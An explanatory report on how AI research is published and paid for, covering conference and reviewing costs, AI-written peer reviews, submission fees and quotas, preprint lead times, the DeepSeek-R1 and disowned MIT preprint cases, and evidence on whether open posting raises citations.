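A conference usually pays for its reviewing system and proceedings out of the same budget as the meeting. The proceedings are cheap to publish. ICML's, for example, appear in a series that JMLR started. The income comes mainly from registration fees and from companies that sponsor the event, often to recruit. People who attend without presenting therefore help pay for the handling of every paper, including the rejected ones.

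Travel can easily cost an author more than registration. Suppose two doctoral students, one in Paris and one in Nairobi, each had a paper at the 2026 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Bremen, Germany. The amounts below are assumed round numbers.

| Expense | From Paris | From Nairobi |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | $600 | $600 |
| Travel | $250 | $1,100 |
| Five nights' accommodation | $750 | $750 |
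| Meals and local transport | $250 | $250 |
| Visa | $0 | $100 |
| Total | $1,850 | $2,800 |

On these assumptions, the student from Nairobi needs almost as much money as the median gold journal charges. A grant or supervisor may cover it, and the student gets to meet other researchers. But waivers for article processing charges often favour authors in poorer countries, while travelling to a conference in Europe tends to cost them more.

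Visas also add some financial risk. IJCAI issues invitation letters for visa applications only to people who have already paid to register. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held its 2026 conference in Singapore in late January. Under its registration terms, it deducted $100 from every refund and accepted no refund requests after 14 December. Someone whose visa was refused over the new year would have missed the deadline.

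Authors can avoid most of these costs, including airfare, if the conference lets them stay at home. ICML began allowing this in 2026. It publishes the papers of authors who don't attend in person but gives them no poster or talk, so they miss the chance to discuss their work with people there, which is a large part of a conference's purpose.

### Paying to submit

Under its *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025), IJCAI charged $100 in 2026 for each submission that shared an author with another submission to the conference. The organisers wanted fewer, better papers, and promised to spend all the money on reviewers. The best reviewers got tiered discounts on registration.

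The exemption is narrow. If a supervisor is an author on three students' papers, all three incur the fee and the group pays $300, even though each student has written only one. A researcher working alone on one paper pays nothing, so the fee spares independent researchers, who would normally find such charges hardest to afford. It is more of a problem for students in a poorly funded laboratory whose supervisor is an author on many papers.

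In *The Price of Peer Review*, Zachariah (2025) feared that the fee would solve a logistical problem by excluding people. He also asked why the burden was still so high if everyone who submits a paper already has to review, and why AI researchers weren't using their own technology to sort submissions.

IJCAI also has smaller charges. Authors can buy up to two extra pages for an accepted survey paper, according to IJCAI's *Call For Papers (Survey Track)*.

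### How much unpaid work goes into reviewing

Reviewers' time is probably the largest cost of a machine learning conference, and it doesn't appear in the accounts. ICLR (2026) received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 meeting, and 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews. That is about 3.9 reviews for each submission. If a review takes four hours, including reading the paper and discussing it afterwards, the total is:

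19,525 submissions × 3.9 reviews × 4 hours ≈ 305,000 hours

Assuming each review takes four hours, reviewing for one conference takes about 169 years of full-time work. At two hours a review, the total would be about 152,000 hours, and at six, about 457,000. These totals exclude the time area chairs spend overseeing reviewers and recommending decisions, and the time authors spend replying.

At $50 an hour, the middle estimate comes to $15 million, or about $780 per submission. The total is more than twice what arXiv spends in a year. No conference could easily pay that much, so organisers ask authors to review in return. ICLR 2026 required every submission to have at least one author who would review three or more papers, unless all its authors were too inexperienced.

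Each ICLR submission received nearly four reviews, so three per submission wouldn't have been enough. When ICLR later compared its lists of authors and reviewers, it found that about 20% of submissions, or roughly 3,900 papers, had no author among the reviewers. About 40% of these papers had an author who had submitted more than one of them, so some people used a lot of reviewing time without reviewing any papers themselves.

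Like ICLR, ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for the main language-processing conferences, is short of reviewers. In its May 2026 round, it told authors that it couldn't reduce anybody's compulsory reviews because it had no volunteers to take them over. In *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle*, it offered to waive the usual penalty for authors who preferred to withdraw their papers.

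### Reviews written by AI

Some reviewers have reduced their workload by letting a language model write the review. In November 2025, after ICLR authors complained about reviews that seemed to come from a chatbot, a researcher offered a bounty for an analysis of all the conference's reviews. Emi (2025) did the analysis in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* and found that 15,899 reviews, or 21%, were wholly AI-written and that more than half showed some use of AI.

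Emi works for Pangram, which sells AI-detection software. He downloaded the public reviews from OpenReview and ran them through a Pangram model that sorts text into five categories, from fully human-written to fully AI-generated. To check for false alarms, he ran the same model on the reviews from ICLR 2022, written before ChatGPT existed. It labeled none of them as fully AI-generated and about one in 10,000 as heavily edited by AI.

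Pangram has an interest in reporting a large number, but false positives on human writing can't explain this one. NeurIPS said in 2026 that internal and external audits had put the false positive rate of Pangram's detector below 0.1%. At 0.1%, the detector would have wrongly flagged about 76 of ICLR's reviews. The boundary between the top categories is less certain. If a reviewer read a paper carefully, made rough notes and asked a model to turn them into prose, the review could look fully AI-generated. The 2022 reviews can't show how often this happens, because nobody was doing it then.

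Emi also found that reviews with more AI text were longer and gave higher scores. He takes the higher scores as evidence that reviewers were using AI to judge the papers as well as to write the reviews, since polishing the prose shouldn't change the score. That is reasonable, but perhaps generous or hurried reviewers are more likely to use AI. ICLR allowed reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result, a policy ICLR (2025) restated when the complaints began.

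If each of the 15,899 reviews took half an hour instead of four hours, total reviewing time for ICLR 2026 would fall from about 305,000 hours to 249,000. Some of that saving would shift work to authors, who have to answer long reviews that may contain little of substance.

Others want conferences to use AI openly. Wei, Holt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that submissions to NeurIPS grew from 1,678 in 2014 to 17,491 in 2024, much faster than the supply of qualified reviewers. They want AI to check facts and comment on draft reviews while people keep making the decisions. They cite an experiment at ICLR 2025 in which 26.6% of reviewers revised their reviews after receiving a model's suggestions. These revisions may improve reviews, but they presumably take reviewers more time.

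*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) proposes a more drastic way to save labour. An optional AI check would turn back papers that aren't ready. One author from each remaining submission would read other papers, so the number of readers would grow with submissions. Only finalists would receive written reviews. Everyone else would lose that feedback, which may be the most useful part of a rejection for a student.

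### Whether arXiv should charge a small fee

People have suggested submission fees for arXiv since at least 2010, when a publisher at the Institute of Physics told Physics World that a small charge would raise money in proportion to the number of papers. Esposito (2011) argued that arXiv could automate the payments and do without the committees its membership scheme requires.

A submission fee of $24 would have covered all costs in fiscal 2025, and a $10 fee would have raised about $2.8 million if nobody had stopped submitting. The deficit was about a dollar a paper. For most machine learning researchers, $10 is trivial next to the cost of a conference trip.

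A $10 fee isn't trivial for some authors, and others may have no easy way to make an international card payment. arXiv could offer waivers, but in *Publishing charges should reflect local economic realities*, Osman and Rooryck describe problems with waivers at journals: applying takes effort, researchers in middle-income countries often don't qualify, and many people find it patronising to have to ask. The paperwork for waiving a $10 fee could easily cost more than the fee.

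A submission fee might also reduce the number of weak papers, though a small one probably wouldn't do much. Fourie (2026) found in *The Price of Submission* that 113 of 500 economics journals charge authors to submit, including 68% of the top 50. In his model, a fee reduces the total demand for reviewers only if authors give up sooner or go to journals that ask for fewer reports. Otherwise, they submit rejected papers to the next journal. A $10 fee would hardly deter someone who expects a publication to help their career or who sells fake papers.

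A fee large enough to hold submissions down would exclude more people than a quota would. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, compares a fee and a quota that produce the same number of submissions. In his model, each author has M drafts and can rank them correctly. A quota lets everyone submit their best K drafts, whereas with a fee, authors submit only the drafts they think are worth the price, which deters some authors much more than others.

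If all authors reacted to the fee in the same way, it would work better than the quota, because an author with several excellent drafts could submit them all. If authors differ enough, the quota produces better submissions on average. When authors are of equal general quality and each has ten drafts and a quota of two, the quota is at least as good once the standard deviation of their sensitivity to the fee reaches about 15% of the mean. Differences in income and funding are surely larger than that.

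AI makes the problem worse, since the fee has to rise as people produce more drafts. Suppose half of the authors are twice as sensitive to the fee as the other half, and the fee is meant to bring the average down to two submissions each. By Lawford's formula, once everyone has eight drafts, the more sensitive half submit nothing and the others submit four each. The model is simple, and real authors don't always know which of their papers is best, but it supports arXiv's decision to cap submissions. TMLR also chose a quota in July 2026, after its submissions tripled in a year.

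These results don't rule out a small fee meant only to raise money, but it would make more sense to charge institutions than authors. The blog Poetic Economics (2010) suggested asking institutions for about $10 per submission, with enough left over to subsidise authors from developing countries. arXiv's membership fees are somewhat similar, but voluntary. About 120 more members at $2,500 a year would have covered the 2025 deficit. Morrisett told Jones that he didn't expect arXiv to introduce user fees or advertising.

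## How much sooner preprints make results available

How much a preprint speeds up the spread of a result depends on the lead (the time between posting and formal publication), the delay between posting and first use by others, and how fast use then spreads.

Researchers have directly measured how much sooner preprints appear than published papers in physics, mathematics, economics, biology and computer security. For machine learning, the best guide to this gap is the conference calendar. Other studies have measured how quickly AI papers gather citations, but not how much of that speed is due to preprints. There is little evidence on when machine learning results were first used, apart from a few famous cases.

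### The lead over formal publication

Xie, Shen and Wang (2021), in *Is preprint the future of science?*, used a Microsoft catalogue that contained 2.8 million preprints from 1991 to 2020. Among those that a journal or conference later published, the preprint appeared online an average of about 14 months before the published version. The lead was shortest in biology, at about seven months, and longest in economics, at 822 days (about 27 months).

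The 14-month average is a poor guide to conference papers. Half of the preprints were in physics or mathematics, where authors mostly publish in journals, which, unlike conferences, don't have fixed decision dates. The table below uses the dates of NeurIPS 2026 and ICLR 2027 and assumes the author posts the paper on arXiv on the day of the first submission deadline.

| What happens to the paper | Posted | Accepted | Lead over the decision |
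|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR accepts it | 25 September | 16 December | 82 days |
| NeurIPS accepts it | 6 May | 24 September | 141 days |
| NeurIPS rejects it, then ICLR accepts it | 6 May | 16 December | 224 days |

The proceedings come out later, which lengthens the preprint's lead. Even so, a paper would probably have to be rejected several times for that lead to reach 14 months.

Posting an ICLR submission on arXiv makes it available hardly any sooner, because submissions are already public on OpenReview. The arXiv copy mainly adds the authors' names and a place in arXiv's daily announcement.

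*How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) examined ICML 2023 submissions and found that more than 25% of them were on arXiv before the deadline and more than 50% before the authors received their reviews. The rest were posted late in the process or not at all, so their results became available little or no sooner.

The closest direct measurement comes from computer security, another field that publishes mainly at conferences. Of the 2,537 papers from four leading security conferences in *TopVenues* (2026), 29% had a preprint. The median preprint appeared 154 days before the start of the month in which the conference met. A quarter appeared less than 47 days ahead, and a tenth appeared more than 442 days ahead. The median is close to the lead time implied by the conference calendar in machine learning.

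The lead also varies between fields that rely on journals. Larivière, Sugimoto and colleagues (2013), in *arXiv e-prints and the journal of record*, matched arXiv's papers with a large index of journals. On average, the journal version came out less than half a year after the arXiv version in physics and more than a year after it in mathematics. The delay had shortened since the 1990s. Journals may have become faster, and some authors may have started waiting for acceptance before posting. The study is of little use for computer science, because the index left out most conference proceedings and fewer than 20% of arXiv's computer science papers had a match.

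In AI, releasing a result even a few months sooner can determine whether it is still current when people read it. For *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) collected 1,845 papers from 2023 to 2026 that tested large language models, many of them for medical uses, and recorded the age of the newest model in each. The median age was 218 days in preprints and 504.5 days in journal articles. By 2026, 97% of the papers whose model had an identifiable successor came out after the successor had been released.

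Peer review explains only part of the difference. Gabashvili found the date the journal received the manuscript for about a third of the journal articles. The median model was 299 days old on that date, and the median article came out 137 days later. After she adjusted for the year and for how she had found the papers, models in journal submissions were on average 109 days older at submission than models in preprints were at posting. She compared different papers rather than two versions of the same paper, so this gap may exist because people in a hurry are more likely to post preprints. Still, posting at submission would typically make these results public about four and a half months sooner, though it would not shorten the longer period before submission.

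### First use and the spread of citations

In physics, mathematics and astronomy, Larivière and colleagues found that arXiv versions were cited sooner than journal versions, but that their citations also declined sooner. This is partly because authors switch to citing the journal version once it exists, which also helps explain why the average arXiv paper in a reference list was only 2.2 years old, compared with 7.1 years for all references. Larivière and colleagues also cite an earlier study of four astronomy journals, in which readers almost stopped opening the arXiv copy once the journal article was out.

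*The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* (2024) gives a rough idea of how long machine learning research takes to reach practical use. Papers on subjects such as fairness and privacy took about a year on average to reach a code repository (a website where programmers share software) and more than eight years to reach a patent. A five-month lead is therefore large compared with the time to reach a repository but small compared with the time to reach a patent.

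More people have studied the spread of citations. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports that the average time AI papers took to reach 25 citations fell from 1,150 days to about 700. But this average can include only papers that reached 25 citations, and recent papers have had time to do so only if they were cited quickly. Far more people also now write papers, and therefore cite them.

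Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, followed the use of 62 language models in more than 108,000 papers. Models released each year reached peak use in 27% less time than those released the year before. At that rate, the time to peak would fall by about 61% over three years. Use of newer models also declined sooner, so researchers were both adopting and replacing them faster.

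Papers also cite more recent work than they used to. Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, examined about 300,000 arXiv papers and found that the average age of references in AI fell from above 12 years in 2013 to below seven in 2022. *Forgotten Knowledge* (2023) reports that about 62% of the papers cited in language processing research came from the previous five years.

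Growth alone could have produced much the same trend without preprints. If researchers chose their references at random from everything already published in a field that had long been growing at an annual rate g, the average reference would be 1 / ln(1 + g) years old. That is 11.6 years in a field growing by 9% a year and 5.5 years in one growing by 20%. Nguyen and Eger also attribute the trend to how fast these fields produce new work.

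None of these measurements separates the effect of preprints from the effects of everything else that has sped up in AI. How earlier availability affects a paper's total citations is a separate question.

### DeepSeek-R1 before *Nature* published it

DeepSeek posted its paper on the R1 model in January 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version on 17 September, almost eight months later. By then, other groups had reproduced the main result and many people had used the model.

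Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* how they trained a first version, R1-Zero, by trial and error. They gave the model problems whose answers a computer could check and rewarded it for correct final answers, without showing it human examples of reasoning. During training, its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. They added further training stages for R1 itself, partly because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

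*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, a survey from May 2025, already summarised many replications of R1. The groups involved used similar training procedures and openly available data, and reached comparable performance. In September, Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said that almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models might have drawn on R1 in some way. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, which quotes her, reports that people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times by then.

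Other groups relied mainly on the paper to replicate DeepSeek's model. DeepSeek had not released all the details of its implementation, so these groups had to rebuild the training procedure from the paper's description. They could not have learned how to train such a model from the finished weights, though the weights probably helped by letting them compare results.

The downloads, though, depended on the weights. Few readers could have afforded to repeat the training, which cost DeepSeek $294,000 on top of about $6 million for the model it started from. With the weights, readers could run R1 and test it on their own problems. Sun's group, for example, tried it on scientific tasks such as analysing data. DeepSeek also released smaller, cheaper-to-run models that it had trained with R1's help.

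DeepSeek-R1's weights probably influenced other companies more than its paper did. According to Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”*, Chinese companies released more open models between February and July 2025, and Baidu and Moonshot, which had kept most of theirs closed, began to open them. The timing suggests that R1 encouraged this, but competition among those companies may have led to it anyway.

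Peer review improved DeepSeek's paper without changing its central finding. DeepSeek toned down language that made the model sound human and added details about the training data and the model's safety. The documents published with the final version also gave the training cost for the first time. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* describes the company's willingness to let outside scientists examine the model for publication as rare for an AI company.

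The eight months of public use also helped with the review. Some people suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, couldn't completely rule out that it had, but he pointed to other laboratories' replications as evidence that the method worked well without such examples.

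Most preprints get far less attention than R1, whose release was so prominent that US share prices fell sharply. R1 shows how fast an idea can spread when readers have a clear description, a working model and a strong reason to care.

### How readers find preprints

arXiv announces new papers daily, and readers can have the list for their subject sent to them by email. Few can read all of it. In October arXiv received about 1,900 submissions per weekday across all subjects, so people need ways to filter them.

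Physicists have long had a good way to find papers. In a survey that Larivière and colleagues cite, nearly 90% of high-energy physicists relied on arXiv and SPIRES, a catalogue of the field's papers, for this. Machine learning researchers instead use a mix of search engines, recommendation sites and personal contacts. Google Scholar suggests papers related to a researcher's own work, and Hugging Face has a page where users vote for new papers. A doctoral student told Zhou and colleagues that he no longer looks through conference proceedings and instead chooses papers by their relevance to his needs.

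A preprint shared on social media can reach thousands of people on the day it appears, but social media also affects which papers get noticed. One of the other doctoral students in the study found the pace exhausting. He said researchers could once spend a year on a good problem, but now looked for easier ones they could finish quickly. But an assistant professor found that more people came to his conference talks after he began posting on arXiv.

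Code repositories attract readers who would rather run a method than read about it. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *How many preprints have actually been printed and why*, found linked code for only 11.3% of preprints in AI and related subjects from 2008 to 2017, though the site they used favoured recent papers and probably missed some. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* says that posting a preprint and its code during review is now standard practice at the top AI conferences.

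AI research assistants are the newest way to find papers. A researcher can ask one a question and get a summary of relevant work, including papers that came out that week. Preprints suit these tools well because programs can read the full text for free. But the summary may not include whether anyone has reviewed a paper, and a reader who never opens the original could easily miss this.

### How much peer review filters and changes

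All these channels can spread a mistake as quickly as a good result. The share of preprints that eventually pass peer review is one way to judge the risk. Lin and colleagues found published versions of about 77% of 141,961 computer science preprints posted on arXiv between 2008 and 2017. For 28.7% of the preprints, arXiv's own records named the journal or conference. Another 37.0% had the same title and first author as a paper in one of two large publication databases, and a language model trained to recognise retitled papers found a further 11.4%.

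The last group is less certain than the others because the model was right only 78% of the time when Lin and colleagues tested it. The share that passed review is therefore probably between 66% and 77%, unless the databases missed many publications. That share fell over the decade. Xie and colleagues found a much lower share, 41%, across all sciences.

These figures aren't error rates, because reviewers can accept a wrong paper and authors may never submit a good one. The ADADELTA preprint, which describes a method for training neural networks, never appeared in a journal or conference but had more than 3,000 citations by 2019. Most unpublished preprints were rarely cited, though. The median one had one citation, compared with ten for the median published preprint.

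There is less evidence on how much a paper changes during review. Zhou and colleagues cite work that found that most revisions after posting were minor, which fits what happened to R1. Such comparisons need a published version, so they leave out rejected papers, which may have had worse problems. Changes also aren't always improvements. An associate professor in Zhou and colleagues' study said that some authors make changes they disagree with to satisfy reviewers, and prefer the original arXiv version.

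Even when review improves a paper, arXiv readers may not see the changes. Of the preprints that Lin and colleagues traced to a publication, 60.5% had only one version on arXiv. Some authors posted only after acceptance, so that version already included the changes from review. If an author posted before review and never updated the file, arXiv still has the text that went to the reviewers.

Policymakers also see a lot of unreviewed work. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) found that preprints made up 41.9% of the citations to research articles in public comments on AI regulation. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 43.5% have since appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. That share will probably rise, because many are recent.

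### The preprint that MIT disowned

In November 2024 an MIT doctoral student in economics posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* on arXiv. The paper described a US company with more than 1,000 scientists that had given some of them an AI tool for designing materials before others. According to a later account in The Decoder, scientists with the tool reportedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations.

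The Wall Street Journal, *Nature* and The Atlantic covered the findings. Two prominent MIT economists praised the paper, and one of them, Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, called it "fantastic", according to Futurism's *More than just embarrassing*.

Doubts reached MIT fairly quickly. In January 2025, a computer scientist who knew about materials science raised concerns with Acemoglu and the other economist, David Autor, according to TechCrunch's *MIT disavows doctoral student paper on AI's productivity benefits*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The two economists passed the concerns on, and MIT began a confidential review in early February.

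Meanwhile, people outside MIT kept using the paper. On 27 March, the Congressional Research Service's *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* (2025) presented the 44% result to members of the US Congress as one of three case studies. The European Central Bank also cited the paper in a text that Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* dates to 1 April.

On 16 May, MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) announced that the university had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT cited student privacy laws for not saying what was wrong. Acemoglu and Autor added that nobody should rely on the findings. The same day, the Congressional Research Service removed the study from its briefing. The first version had said that AI tools helped less experienced workers most in two cases and already productive scientists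 most in the third. The new version kept only the first two cases, which changed the briefing's overall message.

Supporters of open posting often respond to worries about errors by arguing that it also speeds up correction, since anyone can examine a preprint but only a few reviewers see a confidential submission. This case partly supports them. An outsider with the right expertise spotted a problem about two months after the paper appeared. The student had submitted the paper to a leading economics journal, which had not published it by May. Economics preprints take more than two years on average to reach publication, so a correction could have come much later if it had depended on the journal publishing the paper.

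But the warning reached the public much more slowly than the paper had. MIT made its announcement more than three months after starting its review, and both the congressional briefing and the central bank's text came out in that time. MIT had reason to keep an unproven accusation private, but readers of the arXiv page had no sign that anything was wrong. The university told the student to request a withdrawal, and when the student didn't, it asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn.

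The MIT paper's results were also much harder to check than R1's. Other laboratories could test DeepSeek's method by training their own models, but the MIT paper's readers had to trust one student's account of an unnamed company's records. Peer review might not have helped, because reviewers usually assume the data are real.

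## Whether open posting causes more citations

Papers that are free online usually have more citations than papers that aren't, sometimes several times as many. Researchers have argued since 2001 about how much of this advantage comes from free access. The best experiments suggest that making a published article free adds few citations or none, at least in fields where most researchers' libraries already subscribe to the journals. Posting a paper early probably does bring some extra citations, but authors may also choose their better papers to post early, and the two effects are hard to separate.

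### Three explanations and what they predict

*The Effect of Use and Access on Citations* (Kurtz, Eichhorn and colleagues, 2005) sets out three possible reasons for the citation advantage of open papers: wider access, early view (people could read the paper sooner) and selection (better papers, and those by better-known authors, are more likely to be posted online). All three may operate at once, but their predictions differ.

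| Explanation | If a journal opens randomly chosen articles on publication day | As the years pass |
|---|---|---|
| Wider access | Open articles gain citations | The gap lasts while other papers stay closed |
| Early view | No gain, because nobody can read them any sooner | The percentage gap shrinks |
| Selection | No gain, because nobody chose them for their quality | The gap lasts |

Suppose a paper receives two citations a month from the day it goes online. If the author posts it six months before publication, it will have 36 citations a year after publication, 50% more than the 24 for an identical paper that wasn't posted early. Five years after publication, the totals are 132 and 120, a 10% advantage.

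Selection can produce a much larger gap that persists over time. Suppose free access has no effect on citations to a set of 1,000 papers. The 200 strong papers get 20 citations each and the 800 ordinary ones get four. Authors post 80% of the strong papers but only 20% of the ordinary ones.

| | Strong papers | Ordinary papers | Average citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted | 160 | 160 | 12.0 |
| Not posted | 40 | 640 | 4.9 |

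The posted papers have 143% more citations on average, although posting did not increase the citations of any of them. If a coin toss had decided which papers to post, both groups would average about 7.2 citations.

Kurtz and his team looked for all three effects in astronomy. In the late 1990s, a NASA-funded database put scanned back issues of the field's main journals online for free. Citations to those old articles didn't rise, though they should have if wider access mattered. Citations to articles less than a year old did rise as arXiv became popular. The increase was about the same as if journals had started publishing everything five or six months sooner, which looks like an early-view effect.

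One test for selection used 2,592 articles from the *Astrophysical Journal* in 2003. The 1,909 on arXiv had 2.11 times as many citations on average as the other 683. If posting had multiplied every paper's citations by 2.11, about 16 of the 200 most cited articles would have been absent from arXiv. Only six were absent from it, which would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 simulations. The simplest explanation is that astronomers were more likely to post their strongest papers. However, the test assumes that posting increases every paper's citations by the same proportion, and strong papers may benefit more from extra readers than weak ones.

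### Lawrence's count of computer science papers

The debate began with computer science. Lawrence (2001), in *Online or Invisible?*, examined 119,924 conference articles in computing and related subjects. He used ResearchIndex, a search service for papers on the web, to find which were free online and how often each was cited, excluding self-citations.

Offline articles in Lawrence's study averaged 2.74 citations and online ones 7.03, which is 157% more. This understates the difference, because older articles had more time to collect citations and were less likely to be online. When Lawrence compared articles from the same year and averaged the results for 1990 to 2000, online articles had 4.5 times as many citations.

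He also compared online and offline articles from the same conference in the same year, using 1,494 meetings with at least five articles of each kind. Online articles had on average 336% more citations. The median was 158%, because a few meetings with very large gaps raised the average. Online articles were cited more at 90% of the meetings.

Lawrence acknowledged that his data couldn't establish the cause. He thought easier access played a significant part, because papers at the same conference should be of similar quality, especially if the conference is very selective. At the 20 most cited meetings, the average gap was still 286%.

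But passing the same peer review doesn't make papers equally good. Davis and Fromerth (2006) found that 12% of the articles in a mathematics sample received half of all the citations, even though journals had accepted them all. If authors put only their best work online, differences that large could produce Lawrence's gap even if access had no effect. Some authors may also have put a paper online because it was already well known and people kept asking for it. *Nature* ran an edited version of Lawrence's article under the title *Free online availability substantially increases a paper's impact* (2001), a much stronger claim about the cause than Lawrence made.

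### Early and late posting at AI conferences

*Citation Count Analysis for Papers with Preprints* (Feldman, Lo and Ammar, 2018) came closer to the question machine learning researchers face today of when to post a paper. It examined 4,392 papers published between 2007 and 2016 at 16 computer science conferences, including ICML, NeurIPS and ACL. Every paper was on arXiv, so the study compared early posting with late posting, not free papers with closed ones.

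They counted a paper as early if it was on arXiv within 28 days of the conference's submission deadline, a stand-in for the decision date, which they didn't have for every conference. They then modelled the citations each paper received in the calendar year after the conference. In simplified form, the regression is:

ln(expected citations) = starting level + b × early posting + author effect + conference effect + c × time on arXiv

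The author effect depends on the highest h-index among a paper's authors. An h-index of 20 means someone has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each. Feldman and his co-authors divided the papers into ten groups by this number, and papers in the top group had nearly three times the expected citations of those in the bottom group.

The estimate of b was 0.50, which means that early papers had about 65% more citations (e^0.50 ≈ 1.65) than late ones with similar authors at the same conference. The 95% confidence interval runs from 41% to 94%, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference was 75% for "influential" citations, which exclude self-citations and count only citing papers that made substantial use of the cited work.

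The h-index can't account for which papers an author chooses to post early. If a professor posts her three best papers early and holds back two weaker ones until a conference accepts them, her h-index is the same for all five. The h-index also reflects past work, so it misses a student's first big idea, and it doesn't include the laboratory's fame or publicity budget. Feldman and his co-authors acknowledged that they hadn't controlled for paper quality or affiliation, and said the result wasn't causal.

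The model doesn't adjust for the year of publication either. Posting on arXiv and writing AI papers both became much more common between 2007 and 2016. Later papers were therefore probably more likely to be on arXiv early and had more people to cite them, which would inflate the 65%. A smaller bias may work in the other direction. If posting early on arXiv slightly raises a paper's chance of acceptance, as Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) thought possible, the sample of accepted papers will include some weaker ones that were posted early.

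Time on arXiv had no clear effect of its own in the regression, which seems to count against an early-view explanation. But papers posted early have nearly always been up for longer, so the effects of early posting and time on arXiv are hard to separate.

The 65% is also high compared with other estimates. *An analysis of the effects of sharing research data, code, and preprints* (2024) covered many sciences and found that papers with a preprint had about 20% more citations. Sharing data was associated with another 4%, and sharing code with no clear difference. These findings, too, are only correlations.

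### Why physics and mathematics gave different answers

Moed (2006), in *The effect of "Open Access" upon citation impact*, compared articles in 24 journals of condensed matter physics. His figures imply that articles on arXiv had about 2.3 times as many citations as the others in the first three years after publication, and about 1.9 times as many in years four to six. This decline is what we would expect if part of the advantage came from articles being available before journal publication.

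The typical arXiv article had appeared there six months before its journal published it. Moed compared articles with similar numbers of citations, shifting the citation curve for arXiv articles six months later. For the first two years, the shifted curve roughly matched the curve for the other articles.

Selection seemed to matter even more. Authors whose other work was highly cited wrote a larger share of the arXiv articles. Moed therefore compared each author's arXiv articles with their other articles in the same journal. For authors with more than four articles, the typical citation ratio was only about 1.3 in the first three years and 1.07 in years four to six. He didn't test whether authors posted their better papers, so even the remaining 7% may not be due to access. Elsevier, which sells journal subscriptions, paid for part of the research, but the NASA-funded work by Kurtz and his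 team had reached a similar conclusion.

Davis and Fromerth got a different answer about early view. They studied 2,765 articles in four mathematics journals, of which 511 were on arXiv. The arXiv articles had 35% more citations than the rest, or about 1.1 extra per article. If early view had caused this, articles posted long before publication should have been cited more than those posted just before. After adjusting for age and journal, articles posted a year earlier had less than 2% more citations, a difference well within the range of chance.

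They favoured selection as the explanation, partly because articles that authors had posted only after publication had the most citations, averaging 4.2 against 2.6 for those posted beforehand. Authors may have later uploaded the articles that had already done well. But some of those articles may have been older, and the averages don't adjust for age, so they can't show whether selection explains the difference.

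Differences in how quickly the two fields cite new work can explain the two results. Most mathematics journals have a citation half-life of more than ten years, meaning that at least half of the citations they receive go to articles over a decade old, so a head start of a few months makes little difference. Condensed matter physicists cite new work much faster, so the same head start gives a paper a visible lead. Machine learning is probably closer to physics because its researchers mostly cite recent papers, but the percentage advantage should fade there too.

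### A journal that put up a paywall

Neither study could separate the effect of free access from the effect of being on arXiv, because the two coincided in their samples. A change at the *Astrophysical Journal* accidentally made it possible to separate them. The journal's online edition was free to everyone in 1997. On 1 January 1998 it introduced a paywall that closed each new article to non-subscribers for three years, but the 1997 articles stayed free.

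Kurtz and Henneken (2007), in *Open Access does not increase citations for research articles*, used a change in access as a natural experiment. They compared 1,408 articles from 1997, which were free, with 1,105 from 1998, which were closed, using only articles that were not on arXiv. The citation curves of the two groups were almost identical, including in the three years when access differed. In both years, articles on arXiv had about twice as many citations as the others.

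So the citation advantage was associated with being on arXiv, not with being free to read. This doesn't show that arXiv caused the advantage, because authors chose what to post. The evidence also comes from one journal in a well-funded field. Kurtz had suggested earlier that anyone with the money, training and data to do astronomy almost certainly had access to its main journals already.

### Two randomised trials

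Choosing the free articles at random is the best way to remove selection bias. Davis, Lewenstein and colleagues did this at 11 journals of the American Physiological Society in *Open access publishing, article downloads, and citations* (2008). Between January and April 2007, they randomly chose 247 articles to be free on the publisher's website from publication. The other 1,372 stayed behind the paywall for the usual year. The journals' editors had no say in the choice. The researchers told authors about the trial in advance and let them opt out, but none did.

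Over six months the free articles had 89% more full-text downloads, 42% more PDF downloads and 23% more visitors, not counting known web robots. They had 24% fewer abstract views, presumably because readers could go straight to the article.

The extra reading produced no visible gain in citations. Nine to 12 months after publication, 59% of the free articles had been cited at least once, compared with 63% of the others. After adjusting for article length, journal and other factors, Davis and his team estimated that free access lowered citations by 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% fewer to 10% more. The trial was strong evidence against a large gain in the first year, but it couldn't exclude a small one. Its designers had calculated that they could reliably detect a difference of about 20%.

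Davis (2011), in *Open access, readership, citations*, reported a larger trial that followed articles from 36 journals in the sciences, social sciences and humanities for three years. The trial made 712 of the 3,245 articles, chosen at random, free to read. Downloads of the free articles almost doubled in the first year, according to EASE's summary for journal editors, *A randomized controlled trial of scientific journal publishing* (2011). But researchers cited them no more often and no earlier than the others, as Physics World's *Study queries open access benefits* reported.

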